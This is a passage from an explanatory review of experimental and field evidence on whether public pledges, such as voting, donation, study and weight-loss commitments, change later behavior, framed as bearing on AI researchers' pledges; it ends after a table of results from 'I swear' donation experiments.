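# Do public pledges change later behavior? The social-science evidence and what it predicts for AI researchers' pledges

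## What a public pledge is and how its effect is measured

A public pledge is a promise, visible to others, to do or not do something later. Teenagers pledge to stay virgins until marriage, donors pledge to give away a share of their income, and students pledge to vote. An AI researcher might pledge to leave a project if its risks passed a stated level. Pledges are easy to collect, and people who sign them often behave differently from people who don't. It is harder to establish whether signing caused the difference, and many studies in psychology, economics and political science have tried to find out.

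Most public pledges are what behavioral scientists call soft commitments. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults* (Coupe, Peters and colleagues, 2019) defines these as commitments that another person witnesses and that carry no material reward. A hard commitment, by contrast, puts money at stake. A public pledge also differs from a private resolution, which has no audience, from an enforceable contract, which gives someone the power to punish a breach, and from a petition, which asks someone else to act and leaves the signer free to do nothing further.

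Researchers sometimes describe signing a petition as taking a pledge. In an experiment in *From slacktivism to activism*, participants "took the pledge" by clicking a Like button, typing their initials or signing with the cursor. The text was a petition in favor of evidence-based policy research, and it committed them to no particular act. A finding about such signatures is therefore weak evidence about people who promise to do something themselves.

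### Keeping rate, pledge effect and retention

The keeping rate is the share of pledgers who do what they pledged over a stated period. The pledge effect is the difference between what pledgers do and what they would have done without pledging. Retention is the share of pledgers still acting on the pledge a given number of years after making it.

Suppose 100 people publicly pledge to get a flu shot this winter, and 70 of them do. Of 100 similar people who made no pledge, 62 get one. The keeping rate is 70%, but the pledge effect is 8 percentage points, because about 62 of the 70 would have gotten a shot anyway. The keeping rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the pledge worked. Researchers can't observe what the same 100 people would have done without pledging, so the 62 is always an estimate, and most of the difficulty in this research is finding a good comparison group.

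Real campaigns produce similar gaps between the keeping rate and the pledge effect. Costa, Schaffner and Prevost (2018), in *Walking the walk?*, followed people whom an environmental group had approached on Colorado campuses before the 2016 election. Of those who signed a pledge to vote, 66.2% voted, compared with 62.6% of those who signed a card asking only for information and a reminder. The pledge effect was therefore about 3.5 points. At the bottom of the range of keeping rates, Meyer and Tripodi (2021) invited people in the waiting room of a local government office to sign up to donate blood. Almost everyone who pledged reneged, so the pledges cannot have led to many donations.

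Intuition is a poor guide to whether people will keep their promises. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chen and Houser in which observers could tell promises from empty talk but overestimated how many promises people would keep. The observers also could not reliably identify the promises that people later broke.

Retention matters for pledges that run for years, such as pledges to give away part of one's income. For these giving pledges, the usual evidence of retention is the recording rate, the share of pledgers who log any donation with the pledge organization in a year. This measure is imperfect because pledgers can give without logging the gift. High retention also does not establish that the pledge had a large effect, because a donor who still gives in year ten might have done so without signing.

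### Selection, and three ways to deal with it

Selection means that people already inclined to act are more likely to pledge. It is the main reason to distrust a simple comparison of pledgers with everyone who did not pledge. In the flu-shot example, if only 40 in 100 of all non-pledgers get a shot, the simple comparison shows a gap of 30 points. If the true effect of the pledge is 8 points, the other 22 come from differences between the people who sign and those who don't. A simple comparison can establish that pledgers and non-pledgers differ, and it may help predict who will act, but it cannot rule out that the pledge had no effect.

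A matched comparison uses only non-pledgers who were similar to the pledgers before the pledge on measured traits, such as age, vaccination history and stated opinion of vaccines. The 62 in the example came from this kind of comparison. Researchers have used it to study virginity pledges, which would be hard to assign to teenagers at random. Matching can remove the influence of traits that were measured well, but not of other traits. If the pledgers were also more conscientious in a way no questionnaire measured, perhaps 66 of them would have had the shot without pledging, and the real effect would be 4 points.

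A randomized trial chooses at random who is asked to pledge, so the groups are similar on average beforehand, even in traits no one measured. Costa and colleagues ran two such trials, one in Pennsylvania and one in Colorado. For each shift, they randomly chose whether organizers carried pledge cards or reminder cards. Across both states, the pledge raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points more than the reminder card did.

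The comparison still has two weaknesses. The organizers recorded only people who signed something, so if reluctant voters refused the pledge but would have signed the reminder card, selection bias could remain. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they note that 69.9% of the Pennsylvania shifts carried pledge cards and 71.3% of the signers there were pledgers, about what one would expect if people refused both cards equally often. Pledgers in Pennsylvania also later received a mailed reminder of their own pledge, while the others received a generic one, so the measured effect combines signing the pledge with being reminded of it.

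### Being asked and agreeing

Chance can decide who is asked to pledge. It cannot make anyone agree, and so a trial yields two different numbers.

Brade, Himmler and colleagues (2024), in *Helping Students to Succeed*, followed 392 new business students at a German university for six years. They randomly assigned 129 of them to a lecture hall where students could sign an agreement to take their exams on the recommended schedule. The agreement was not binding, but signers handed in a copy and got letters every semester reminding them of it. The 115 students who turned up all signed. After five years, 72% of all 129 had graduated, compared with 57% of a control group of 131, an estimated effect of 14.9 percentage points.

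That figure is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of offering the agreement to all 129 students, including the 14 who never saw it. Those 14 were absent, signed nothing and received no letters, so the offer presumably didn't affect them and the whole gain came from the 115 who signed. Dividing 14.9 by the share who signed (115/129, or 0.89) gives an effect of about 16.7 points on those students. *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials* (Edwards, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation for medical trials.

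When nearly everyone signs, the average effect on everyone offered a pledge is close to the effect on those who sign. When few people sign, the two can differ widely. Brade and colleagues cite trials of stricter commitments in which 28%, 12% and 11% of people accepted the offer. At 11%, a commitment that raised success by 30 percentage points among those who took it would raise the average for everyone offered it by 3.3 points, which a small trial would miss.

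The division assumes that the offer has no effect on people who turn it down. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of field experimenters, calls this assumption the exclusion restriction. For pledges it is often doubtful. A student who declines to sign a pledge to vote has still had a conversation about the election. If that conversation leads her to vote, her vote is wrongly counted as an effect of signing.

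Comparing signers with non-signers inside the trial loses the benefit of randomization, because people choose whether to sign. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* makes the same objection to medical analyses that group patients by the treatment they actually received, because those analyses are open to selection bias.

The effect on those who agree is also limited to people who pledge when asked and would not have pledged otherwise. It does not include people who would seek out the pledge on their own. A trial of campus pledge cards may therefore be a weak guide to pledges that people seek out.

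Promises are difficult to assign at random, so Rong and Barton (2021), in *I'll be there*, tried changing a few words in an email inviting people to an experiment, which shifted how many of them promised to come. People who promised attended more often. The causal estimate, which relied only on the change of wording, was positive but imprecise.

### Self-report and loss to follow-up

Even a well-designed study needs a reliable record of what people did. Much research relies on people's own reports, and a pledge gives them another reason to misreport. Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2017), in *Temptation in Vote-Selling*, invited randomly chosen voters in the Philippines to promise not to take money for their votes. Most agreed, and vote-selling fell by 10.9 points in the election where the payments were smallest. But vote-selling was measured by a proxy based on voters' answers to a post-election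 survey. People who promised not to sell their votes may have been more embarrassed to admit doing so, so part of the drop may reflect a change in answers rather than behavior. The trials of voting pledges avoided this problem by using official turnout records, and the German trial did so by using the university's own files.

People can also misreport whether they pledged. Costa and colleagues cite a study of school pupils in which 82% of those who pledged abstinence and then had sex later denied having pledged. A researcher who identifies pledgers by asking them afterwards will miss many who broke their pledge, and so will overestimate how many people keep their pledges.

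Loss to follow-up causes a similar problem. Suppose 100 people pledge to get a flu shot, a later survey reaches 60 of them, and 48 report having had one. The keeping rate is 80% among those who answered, but it is 48% among all 100 if none of the other 40 had the shot. The comparison between groups is also biased if pledge-breakers avoid the survey more than other people do. Random assignment doesn't prevent this. According to *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, if some participants don't take up the treatment, missing data can bias even an analysis that keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group.

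The measured effect of a pledge also depends on when researchers measure it. The 14.9-point gain among the German students shrank to 11.0 points a year later, because some of the control group finished late while everyone in the commitment group had already graduated or left.

### Reading a published result

Studies measure outcomes in different units, such as kilograms, votes and exam credits. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The result is called a standardized effect size. In the flu-shot example, it is 0.08/0.47, or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

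A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With 100 people in each group, the 8-point effect has an interval from about -5 to +21 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one. With 1,000 in each group, the interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. For the voting pledges, it ran from 1 to 6.4 points. The German result is less precise, with a standard error of 5.8 points that implies an interval from roughly 3.5 to 26. That trial also had a group who got reminders without any agreement, and their graduation rate rose by 6.3 points, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The agreement seems to have added something beyond the reminders, though groups of about 130 are too small to show how much.

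Pooling several trials narrows the interval but does not correct flaws in the trials themselves. Coupe and colleagues combined three trials with 409 participants and found 1.5 kg more weight loss with a behavioral contract over periods of up to six months (interval 0.7 to 2.4). At twelve months, the difference across two trials was 1.7 kg (interval 0.0 to 3.4). The comparison groups had received little or no help, so these differences reflect the diet and exercise program that came with the contract as well as the contract itself.

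Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, inflates any average taken over published studies. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues pooled environmental studies in *Commitment and Behavior Change* (2013) and concluded that commitments change behavior, though they called the results mixed. If unsuccessful trials went unpublished, the true average effect is lower than the one they found. Some null results are still published. In an experiment by Bhanot, an economist at Swarthmore College, honor pledges barely affected whether borrowers repaid their loans.

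Preregistration means publicly filing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data, so that researchers can't later pick the analysis that gives the result they want. In Pennsylvania, for example, turnout among pledgers was 0.6 points lower than in the comparison group when everyone contacted is counted, but 4.5 points higher when people who had missed the registration deadline are left out. Leaving them out is reasonable, and a plan filed beforehand is the best proof that researchers chose such an exclusion before seeing the results. The registry entry for *Helping Students to Succeed* (2024) went public in March 2024, four years after the trial ended, so it doesn't provide that proof.

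A direct replication repeats the same procedure on new people, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. The Colorado trial comes close to a direct replication of the Pennsylvania one. The German study agreement tests the broader idea that signing changes behavior, but if it had had no effect, a defender of voting pledges could have blamed the change of setting.

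Researchers disagree about why pledges change behavior when they do. One view, the commitment and consistency hypothesis, is that making a commitment changes people, who then act in ways consistent with it. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) give the example of someone who pledges part of their income to charity and is then more likely to donate when the chance comes. A more skeptical view is that pledges mostly reveal intentions people already had, and sometimes take the place of action. A third view is that a pledge has force only when onlookers or penalties deter people from breaking it.

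## The view that a commitment changes the person who makes it

Robert Cialdini, an American social psychologist, popularized the commitment and consistency hypothesis in *Influence* (1984), a book that explains how salespeople, fundraisers and recruiters get people to say yes. He argued that people who take a stand then feel pressure, from themselves and from others, to act in line with it. Consistency earns other people's trust and avoids their disapproval. It also saves effort, because someone who has already decided needn't weigh the question again every time it comes up. A donor who pledges 10% of her income therefore gains a new reason to give, which can outlast the enthusiasm that led her to sign.

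Cialdini thought that commitments bind most when they are active, public, effortful and freely chosen. Writing a promise down is more active than nodding along, and it leaves a record the writer can't easily explain away. An audience makes backing out embarrassing, and people who have worked for something want to believe it was worth the work. He gave most weight to free choice. Someone who signs for money or under pressure can see that as the reason she signed, and so needn't think of the promise as her own. If that is right, a pledge that an employer requires of its staff should bind them less than one they sought out.

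There is evidence for parts of this list. Cioffi and Garner (1996) asked students to volunteer for an AIDS education project in local schools. Some volunteered by filling in a form that said yes, and others by leaving blank a form for declining. About as many volunteered either way, but 49% of those who had filled in a form turned up, compared with 17% of those who had left one blank. Isenberg and Brauer say that campaigns built on commitment and consistency have had a lot of success in selling products, saving water and energy, and raising donations.

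Psychologists and economists disagree about why a commitment would change the person who makes it, and their explanations imply different things about how long the change should last.

### Dissonance

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to get rid of it. He called the discomfort cognitive dissonance. Someone who has pledged to give 10% of her income and is about to give 2% can end the conflict by giving more or by deciding that the pledge was only an aspiration. Dissonance can therefore explain equally well why people keep their pledges and why they reinterpret them.

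Most tests of the theory don't involve pledges. In the most common experiment, induced compliance, students write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some students that they are free to refuse and simply instructs the others to write. Students who felt free to refuse have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinions further toward the policy. This makes the experiment a fairly close test of the idea that a commitment changes people because they chose it freely.

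*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 3,822 students after exclusions. It was modeled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, far larger than is usual in social psychology. In the new study, students who were told they could refuse rated their freedom to decline at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for the others, so the instructions worked as intended. But the two groups had almost the same opinion of the policy afterward, averaging 2.60 and 2.66. The difference was -0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.10 to 0.04.

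Arguing for the policy did have some effect. Students who wrote about a neutral topic averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation below those who argued against their own view. Dissonance could explain that gap, but so could ordinary persuasion, because people who spend five minutes listing reasons for something may talk themselves into it. The students who argued against their own view also reported more discomfort. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favorable to the policy, which is hard to explain if discomfort caused the change. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they didn't design the study to measure the role of feelings.

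In defense of the theory, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that even the students who had been instructed what to do rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so both groups may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accepted that these ratings were higher than in most earlier work, but they found nine earlier studies with still higher ratings in the same condition, all of which researchers had read as support for the theory. Pauer and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt freer had changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues note that this correlation could arise if people with strong opinions both feel less free and change less. They agree that their result doesn't refute dissonance theory as a whole. But the older evidence for this experiment is weak, because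 most of the earlier studies they list had fewer than 30 people in each condition and none was preregistered.

The replication bears on pledges only indirectly. It measured opinions minutes after the essay, whereas a pledge is meant to change what people do. Pledgers also usually promise something they already believe in, and the conflict comes later, when keeping the promise means giving something up. Still, the result weakens the claim that a freely chosen commitment binds people much more strongly than a required one, so dismissing a pledge because an employer asked for it would require other evidence.

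### Self-perception and the foot in the door

Daryl Bem offered a different explanation in the late 1960s. He proposed that people learn what they care about partly by watching what they do, much as an outsider would. A person who signs a pledge to give concludes that she is generous, and later acts that way. On this account, she need not feel any discomfort, and the effect could grow because each donation gives her more evidence that she is generous.

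The best-known evidence comes from *Compliance without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), which found that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Salespeople call this the foot in the door. In the first experiment, the researchers telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, they asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to list all the products she had. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of women who had received no earlier call.

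A third group, more relevant to pledges, agreed to answer the questions but was never asked them. Like new pledgers, these women had committed themselves without yet doing anything, and 33.3% of them later agreed to the visit. Each group had only 36 women, so the 11-point gap between this group and the women who had received no earlier call could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that doing a small favor leads to doing a larger one much more clearly than it shows that promising does.

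The second experiment produced an even larger gap. Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards. Only 16.7% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76.0% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Even among those first asked to sign an unrelated petition about keeping California beautiful, 47.4% agreed. Freedman and Fraser thought this suggested that people had come to see themselves as the kind of citizen who helps with good causes.

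These percentages include everyone who received the first request, whether or not they agreed to it, as a post for psychology teachers on the Macmillan Learning website points out. That is odd for an experiment about the effect of agreeing, and the original paper doesn't report how many people agreed. But it means the result can't come from leaving out unhelpful people. The result is a very large intention-to-treat effect.

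The psychologist Dariusz Dolinski writes that researchers have run hundreds of experiments on the technique, and that those designed to test Bem's explanation generally reproduced the effect and gave indirect support for self-perception. But *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses tend to find small effects and that no one has obtained an effect as large as the original. It also reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell over the decade. Most plausibly, agreeing to a small request does make people more willing to agree to a larger one, but the effect is modest and depends on the time and place.

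The foot-in-the-door experiments also always include a second request, which the person has to answer. Someone who pledged three years ago to give part of her income may never get another request. If the foot-in-the-door technique explains why pledges work, organizations that contact their pledgers regularly should see a larger effect than those that collect signatures and never follow up.

### The wish to keep one's word

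Economists have concentrated on a simpler possibility, that people dislike breaking promises. This explanation doesn't require the pledger's beliefs or self-image to change. She may lose all interest in the cause and still pay because she said she would.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this with a game between two anonymous players. The first player could take $5 and leave the second with $5, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. Breaking a promise carried no penalty, and a first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the second had been selfish or unlucky.

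When the players couldn't communicate, 44% of the second players chose to roll. When second players could first send a written message, which many used to promise that they would roll, 67% did. Both figures cover all second players, including those who promised nothing, so the difference doesn't depend on honest people being the ones who make promises. Being able to send messages made people more cooperative, even though nothing enforced the promises and keeping one cost the player $4.

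Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. They argued that people feel bad about giving others less than those others expect, and that a promise raises expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, argued that people might instead care about the promise itself, whatever the other person expects. The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise normally both commits the speaker and raises the listener's expectations.

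Vanberg tested whether people keep promises out of guilt about disappointing others' expectations. Pairs of players exchanged messages, and then half of the players who had to decide were secretly moved to someone else's partner. They could see whether the previous player had made that partner a promise. A new partner who had received a promise expected just as much as the original partner would have, so if guilt about expectations were the reason for keeping promises, the switch shouldn't have mattered. But about three-quarters of players kept a promise they had made themselves, while only a little over half were as generous to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Players who were switched were almost equally generous whether or not their new partner had received a promise.

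Later work suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied how much the other player could reasonably expect and found that people who had made a promise were more likely to keep it when that player could expect more.

If people keep promises mainly because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations, then a pledge addressed to the world in general should be weak, because no particular person is counting on it, and it should weaken further as the audience forgets. If people care about keeping their word for its own sake, a pledge could hold for as long as the pledger remembers making it. These experiments can't show how much each motive matters for a pledge that runs for years, because every player made the promise to one person and kept or broke it within the hour, with a few dollars at stake.

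### Towels and ballots

Field experiments get closer to real pledges. *Commitment and Behavior Change: Evidence from the Field* (Baca-Motes, Brown and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 2,416 hotel guests who didn't know they were in an experiment. Some guests made a short, specific commitment at check-in to reuse their towels, and received a lapel pin to symbolize it. They were over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse, and the total number of towels hung up rose by over 40%. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 60 guests in 100 to 75 would be a 25% increase.

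Nobody threatened the guests with a penalty, and they did not know anyone was counting their towels, so fear of getting caught is an unlikely explanation. But the pin may have worked partly as a reminder, and reminders can change behavior even when people haven't promised anything.

Costa and colleagues dealt with this problem better in their vote-pledge trials by comparing the pledge with a reminder card. The overall gain was 3.7 percentage points, but the estimate was 5.6 points among young people who had never voted before. A larger effect on new voters makes sense, since regular voters would probably have voted anyway. This pattern would also be the most useful to campaigners, who gain little from signing up people who always vote.

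These trials are the best evidence in this section that a public promise changes what people do, though the effect is much smaller than in the yard-sign experiment. About 27 pledges would produce one extra vote.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Reviews of this research used to be optimistic. *Can Commitment Change Behavior?* (Katzev and Wang, 1994) reviewed laboratory and field studies of recycling, bus ridership, energy use and other behavior, and concluded that commitment can change what people do, especially in conserving resources. The meta-analysis by Lokhorst and colleagues nearly two decades later also reached a favorable conclusion, but publication bias may have inflated the results of both reviews.

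Researchers rarely test a commitment on its own. Of the ten trials in the weight-loss review by Coupe and colleagues, only two compared the same program with and without a commitment. In one, which followed 211 women in India, those who made a public commitment scored higher on reaching their weight goal at six months (89% compared with 81%), but the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias because of missing outcome data. In the other, an American trial from 1980 with 76 participants, people with a contract lost 4.5% of their weight and people without one lost 3.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The 1.5 kg average quoted earlier includes neither trial.

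The same review gives reason to be cautious about self-reported results. In two trials, participants signed contracts that included exercise goals, but pedometers or similar devices recorded no increase in their activity. The evidence that contracts improved people's diets came from what participants said they had eaten.

Larger reviews cover household action on climate change, but most of the interventions in them don't involve promises. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) combined 144 estimates from trials that measured actual behavior, such as recycling or electricity use. The average effect was very small, at 0.09 standard deviations, but many of the trials simply gave people information or compared them with their neighbors, so that figure is not evidence about pledges.

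The analysis also reports commitment separately, using 10 estimates with a total of 1,446 people. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.70. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 68% of people who made a commitment would do better than the average person who didn't. Nisa and colleagues warn against taking this result at face value, because the studies left out people who refused to commit.

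How much this biases the result depends on when the refusers drop out. If researchers first find people willing to commit and then assign only half of them to do so, the comparison is fair, although the result applies only to willing people. If they ask one group to commit, drop those who refuse, and compare the rest with an entire control group, selection alone could produce a positive result.

Another reason for caution is that the commitment estimates come from small samples, averaging fewer than 150 people each. Across all types of intervention, the average effect was 0.34 in trials with 100 or fewer people per group, but 0.03 in trials with at least 500 per group. Publication bias distorts small trials most, because they reach statistical significance only when their effect happens to look large.

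Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalyzed the same data to correct for unpublished results. They averaged over many statistical models with different assumptions about which results go unpublished, giving more weight to the models that fit the data better. The estimated overall effect fell to zero, and the estimate for commitment fell to 0.09, with a range from -0.03 to 0.52. The data were about twice as likely if commitment had no average effect as if it had one, which is too weak to support a conclusion either way.

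The answer also depends on the method of correction. When Hardaker and colleagues used only models of selective publication, leaving out those that adjust for the tendency of small studies to find larger effects, the estimate for commitment was 0.21, and the data favored an effect by about two to one. Before any correction, their figure for commitment was 0.43, below the original 0.48 because the public dataset contains a different number of commitment studies. The reanalysis gives good reason to discard the large figure, but it doesn't show that commitments have no effect. An effect of around 0.1 would be consistent with the vote pledges, which raised turnout by 3.7 percentage points from a level near 63%, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

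### From a hotel stay to a decade

A hotel guest can keep her promise by hanging up a towel, which takes almost no effort, and the promise ends when she checks out. A voter has to act once, on a date everyone knows, while posters and friends remind her. Someone who pledges a tenth of her income for life has to keep giving thousands of dollars a year while her salary, her family and perhaps her beliefs change, so she has many more chances to stop. Studies of hotel guests and voters can show that a promise can affect behavior, but they provide little basis for estimating how much a pledge increases donations in year ten.

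The explanations discussed above don't fill the gap, because they predict different changes over time. If self-perception is the cause, the effect should grow as a pledger builds up a record of giving. Dissonance could lead her to keep giving or, over the years, to persuade herself that the pledge never applied to her present circumstances. A wish to keep her word could last indefinitely, or could fade once nobody she knows remembers her promise.

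Lokhorst and colleagues describe the general idea behind commitment as a claim about long-term change, but few studies in this field run long enough to test it. In the climate meta-analysis, only 15 studies checked whether effects lasted after the intervention ended, and half of the follow-ups took place within six and a half weeks. The average effect at follow-up was 0.13, with an interval from -0.28 to 0.42, so it could be zero. That average covers all kinds of intervention, and there were too few follow-ups to estimate the effect of commitment alone.

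*Improving weight loss among young adults with excess body weight*, a recent trial with a slightly longer follow-up, gave participants a digital commitment device for 12 weeks as part of a self-regulation program. They lost 1.9 kg. Three months after they lost access to the device, there were reported lasting effects on waist circumference and a measure of body shape, but not on weight. The waist reduction had shrunk from 2.1 cm to 0.8 cm.

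The closest thing to a randomized trial of a long promise is the German study agreement described earlier, which suggests that signing an agreement can affect behavior for longer than a hotel stay or an election season. But those students got letters about their agreement twice a year, and graduating on time was in their own interest. Most people who pledge to give money away, or to leave a job under certain conditions, have promised to give something up, and many will get no regular reminders.

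## The view that pledges reveal intentions or take the place of action

Many people who pledge never do what they promised, and skeptics interpret this in two ways. Some conclude that pledging doesn't change what people do, because those who keep their pledges already meant to act and the rest only wanted to end an awkward conversation. In that case, a pledge campaign does no harm and may help identify who is likely to act. Others conclude that people who pledge become less likely to act because they have already enjoyed the credit, which would mean that the campaign harms its cause.

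We can't tell from the keeping rate which of these is right. Suppose 60 of 100 people pledge to donate, 30 of them do, and nobody else donates. The keeping rate is 50%. The pledges had no effect on the number of donors if 30 of the 100 would have donated anyway, but reduced it by ten if 40 would have.

### Why people make promises they can cheaply break

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, explain why it is odd that anyone pledges. Suppose a donor gets $8 worth of satisfaction from giving $5. She ends up $3 better off whether she gives today or next week, but most people would rather have a benefit sooner. People who want to give should therefore do it now, people who don't should say no, and nobody should pledge.

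Pledging makes more sense if some of the donor's satisfaction comes from deciding to give. Let v be the gift's value to her per dollar she gives, γ the share of that value she feels when she decides, and δ the weight she puts today on something that happens next week. Per dollar, giving now is worth v − 1 to her, and pledging is worth (γ + δ(1 − γ))v − δ. For the donor in the example, v is 1.6. If γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, giving now is worth $3.00 in total and pledging is worth $3.10, so she pledges.

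A week later, she has already had half of her satisfaction. The other half is worth $4, which doesn't cover the $5 cost, so she backs out unless she would pay more than $1 to avoid breaking her word. Without the option of pledging, she would have given. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia note that pledges can reduce giving when people reconsider their decision. A pledge could therefore take the place of a gift even when the donor is sincere.

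Social pressure gives other people a reason to pledge. Someone who has no wish to donate may still hate saying no to a fundraiser's face. Pledging and later backing out postpones the discomfort, which is worthwhile if the discomfort of breaking the promise, multiplied by δ, is smaller than the discomfort of refusing now. Breaking a promise made on a doorstep may be even less uncomfortable, because the fundraiser has left and the donor can tell herself she forgot.

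Finally, the model assumes that people want to look generous, to themselves as well as to others. Giving immediately is the most convincing way to look generous, so the keenest donors do that. Moderately keen people pledge and pay, and the least keen either refuse or pledge and back out. What a pledge signals therefore depends on the person's other options. It suggests that she has doubts if she could have given immediately, but less doubt if she could only pledge or refuse, because then even the most generous people had to pledge.

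### Pledging to give five dollars

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia tested the model on 512 people at the University of California, San Diego, who came to a laboratory twice, a week apart. The researchers asked them to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, and randomly assigned which choices each person had.

Among those who could only give immediately or refuse, 30.9% gave. Among those who could only pledge or refuse, 65.5% pledged, but nearly half of the pledgers backed out a week later, and 34.8% of the whole group ended up giving. In a third group, which could give, pledge or refuse, 21.3% gave immediately and 48.2% pledged. Of those pledgers, 70.8% backed out, but 35.4% of the whole group still ended up giving. These figures exclude the effect of a thank-you note that some pledgers received.

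The two groups who could pledge gave almost equally often, even though their keeping rates were very different, at 53% and 29%. Sorting predicts this pattern. When people could give immediately, many of the more generous ones did, and the remaining pledgers were less likely to pay. A charity that looked only at its keeping rate would have thought the third arrangement much worse than the second. The 70.8% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 pledgers.

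The option to pledge raised total giving by an estimated 4 or 5 percentage points over the immediate request, only a small gain, with an interval from roughly −7 to 16 for the group who could also give at once. These data fit pure sorting, but also a modest loss or a moderate gain. The promise was also very weak, since participants said they would like to donate next week but asked to be approached again then to make their final decision.

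The sorting view does not fully explain the effect of the thank-you note, which the researchers emailed to randomly chosen pledgers on the day they pledged. In the group who could also have given immediately, the note cut the share who backed out from 70.8% to 47.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. It also raised total giving to about 15 points above the level for the immediate request. Pledgers who got the note also said they felt more pressure to donate. Many of the people who would have broken their promises were therefore not firmly set on doing so. The pledge did little on its own, but it let the charity identify whom to press. In the group who could only pledge or refuse, the note made almost no difference.

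### Promises on the doorstep

People who pledge in a laboratory have to come back and be asked again, but most donors don't. Fosgaard and Soetevent (2018), in *Promises Undone*, studied a door-to-door collection for the Danish Refugee Council in Copenhagen, where people could give cash, pay immediately by phone or promise to pay by phone later. The collectors recorded 6,973 addresses and found someone home at 3,197. Of those households, 2,409 gave or promised something, including 327 that promised a later phone payment.

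About two-thirds of the 327 promised payments never arrived. People who did not pay on the day of the collection seem rarely to have paid at all, since only five of the 361 phone payments in the analysis came later. *I'll pay later!* (2022), the University of Copenhagen's summary of the published study, gives the share of broken promises as at least 60%. In it, Fosgaard suggests that some people forget because forgetting spares them both the guilt of refusing and the cost of giving.

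The experiment also tested whether firmer promises would increase donations. Some collectors accepted that the donor would pay later. Others asked how much the donor planned to give, and a third group also wrote the amount on a flyer, signed it and handed it over. Donors made 23% of the promised payments when no amount was stated, 29% when it was spoken and 36% when it was written. Even the difference between 23% and 36% is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The average amount received from people who had put off paying was 16, 22 and 23 kroner, respectively, and those differences could also be due to chance.

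Fosgaard and Soetevent had predicted that people would promise less when the promise was harder to break. In their model, people pledge partly to look good to the collector. Someone might privately want to give 50 kroner but be willing to add 30 to look good. If she can back out freely, she can pledge any amount and still give 50. As backing out gets harder, her gift rises toward 80, and she has more reason to pledge an amount she will actually give. As they predicted, the average pledge was lower when the collector wrote it down, at 57 kroner instead of 85.

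About 45% of the people whom collectors asked for an amount wouldn't name one. In the group asked for a spoken amount, those who refused later gave an average of 5 kroner. In the group that wasn't asked for an amount, the average among everyone who put off paying was 16 kroner. The question seems to have separated likely donors from unlikely ones, though this comparison can't rule out that some people may also have given less because the question annoyed them.

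The experiment has two other limitations. Fewer people refused to donate when the collectors were using pledges, even though collectors asked for an amount only after the donor had agreed to give. This suggests that collectors who used pledges were more persuasive or more involved, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Every household could also pay later, so the experiment can't show whether the charity would have raised more by accepting only immediate gifts.

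### Adding "I swear"

Li, Zang and Niu (2025), in *I swear, I would like to donate later*, tried to strengthen the promise by changing its wording. In four experiments on online donations, they randomly chose who saw a pledge that included the words "I swear". In the first three, they asked Chinese students for 5 yuan, and in the fourth, they asked American adults for $1 from money they had just earned. Participants could give immediately only in the third and fourth experiments.

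| Experiment | People analyzed | Pledgers who paid: plain wording | Pledgers who paid: "I swear" | All who donated: plain wording | All who donated: "I swear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 (pledgers only) | 49% | 74% | – | – |
| 2 | 385 | 58% | 79% | 42% | 55% |
| 3 | 362 | 59% | 77% | 57% | 67% |
| 4 | 389 | 38% | 70% | 33% | 43% |

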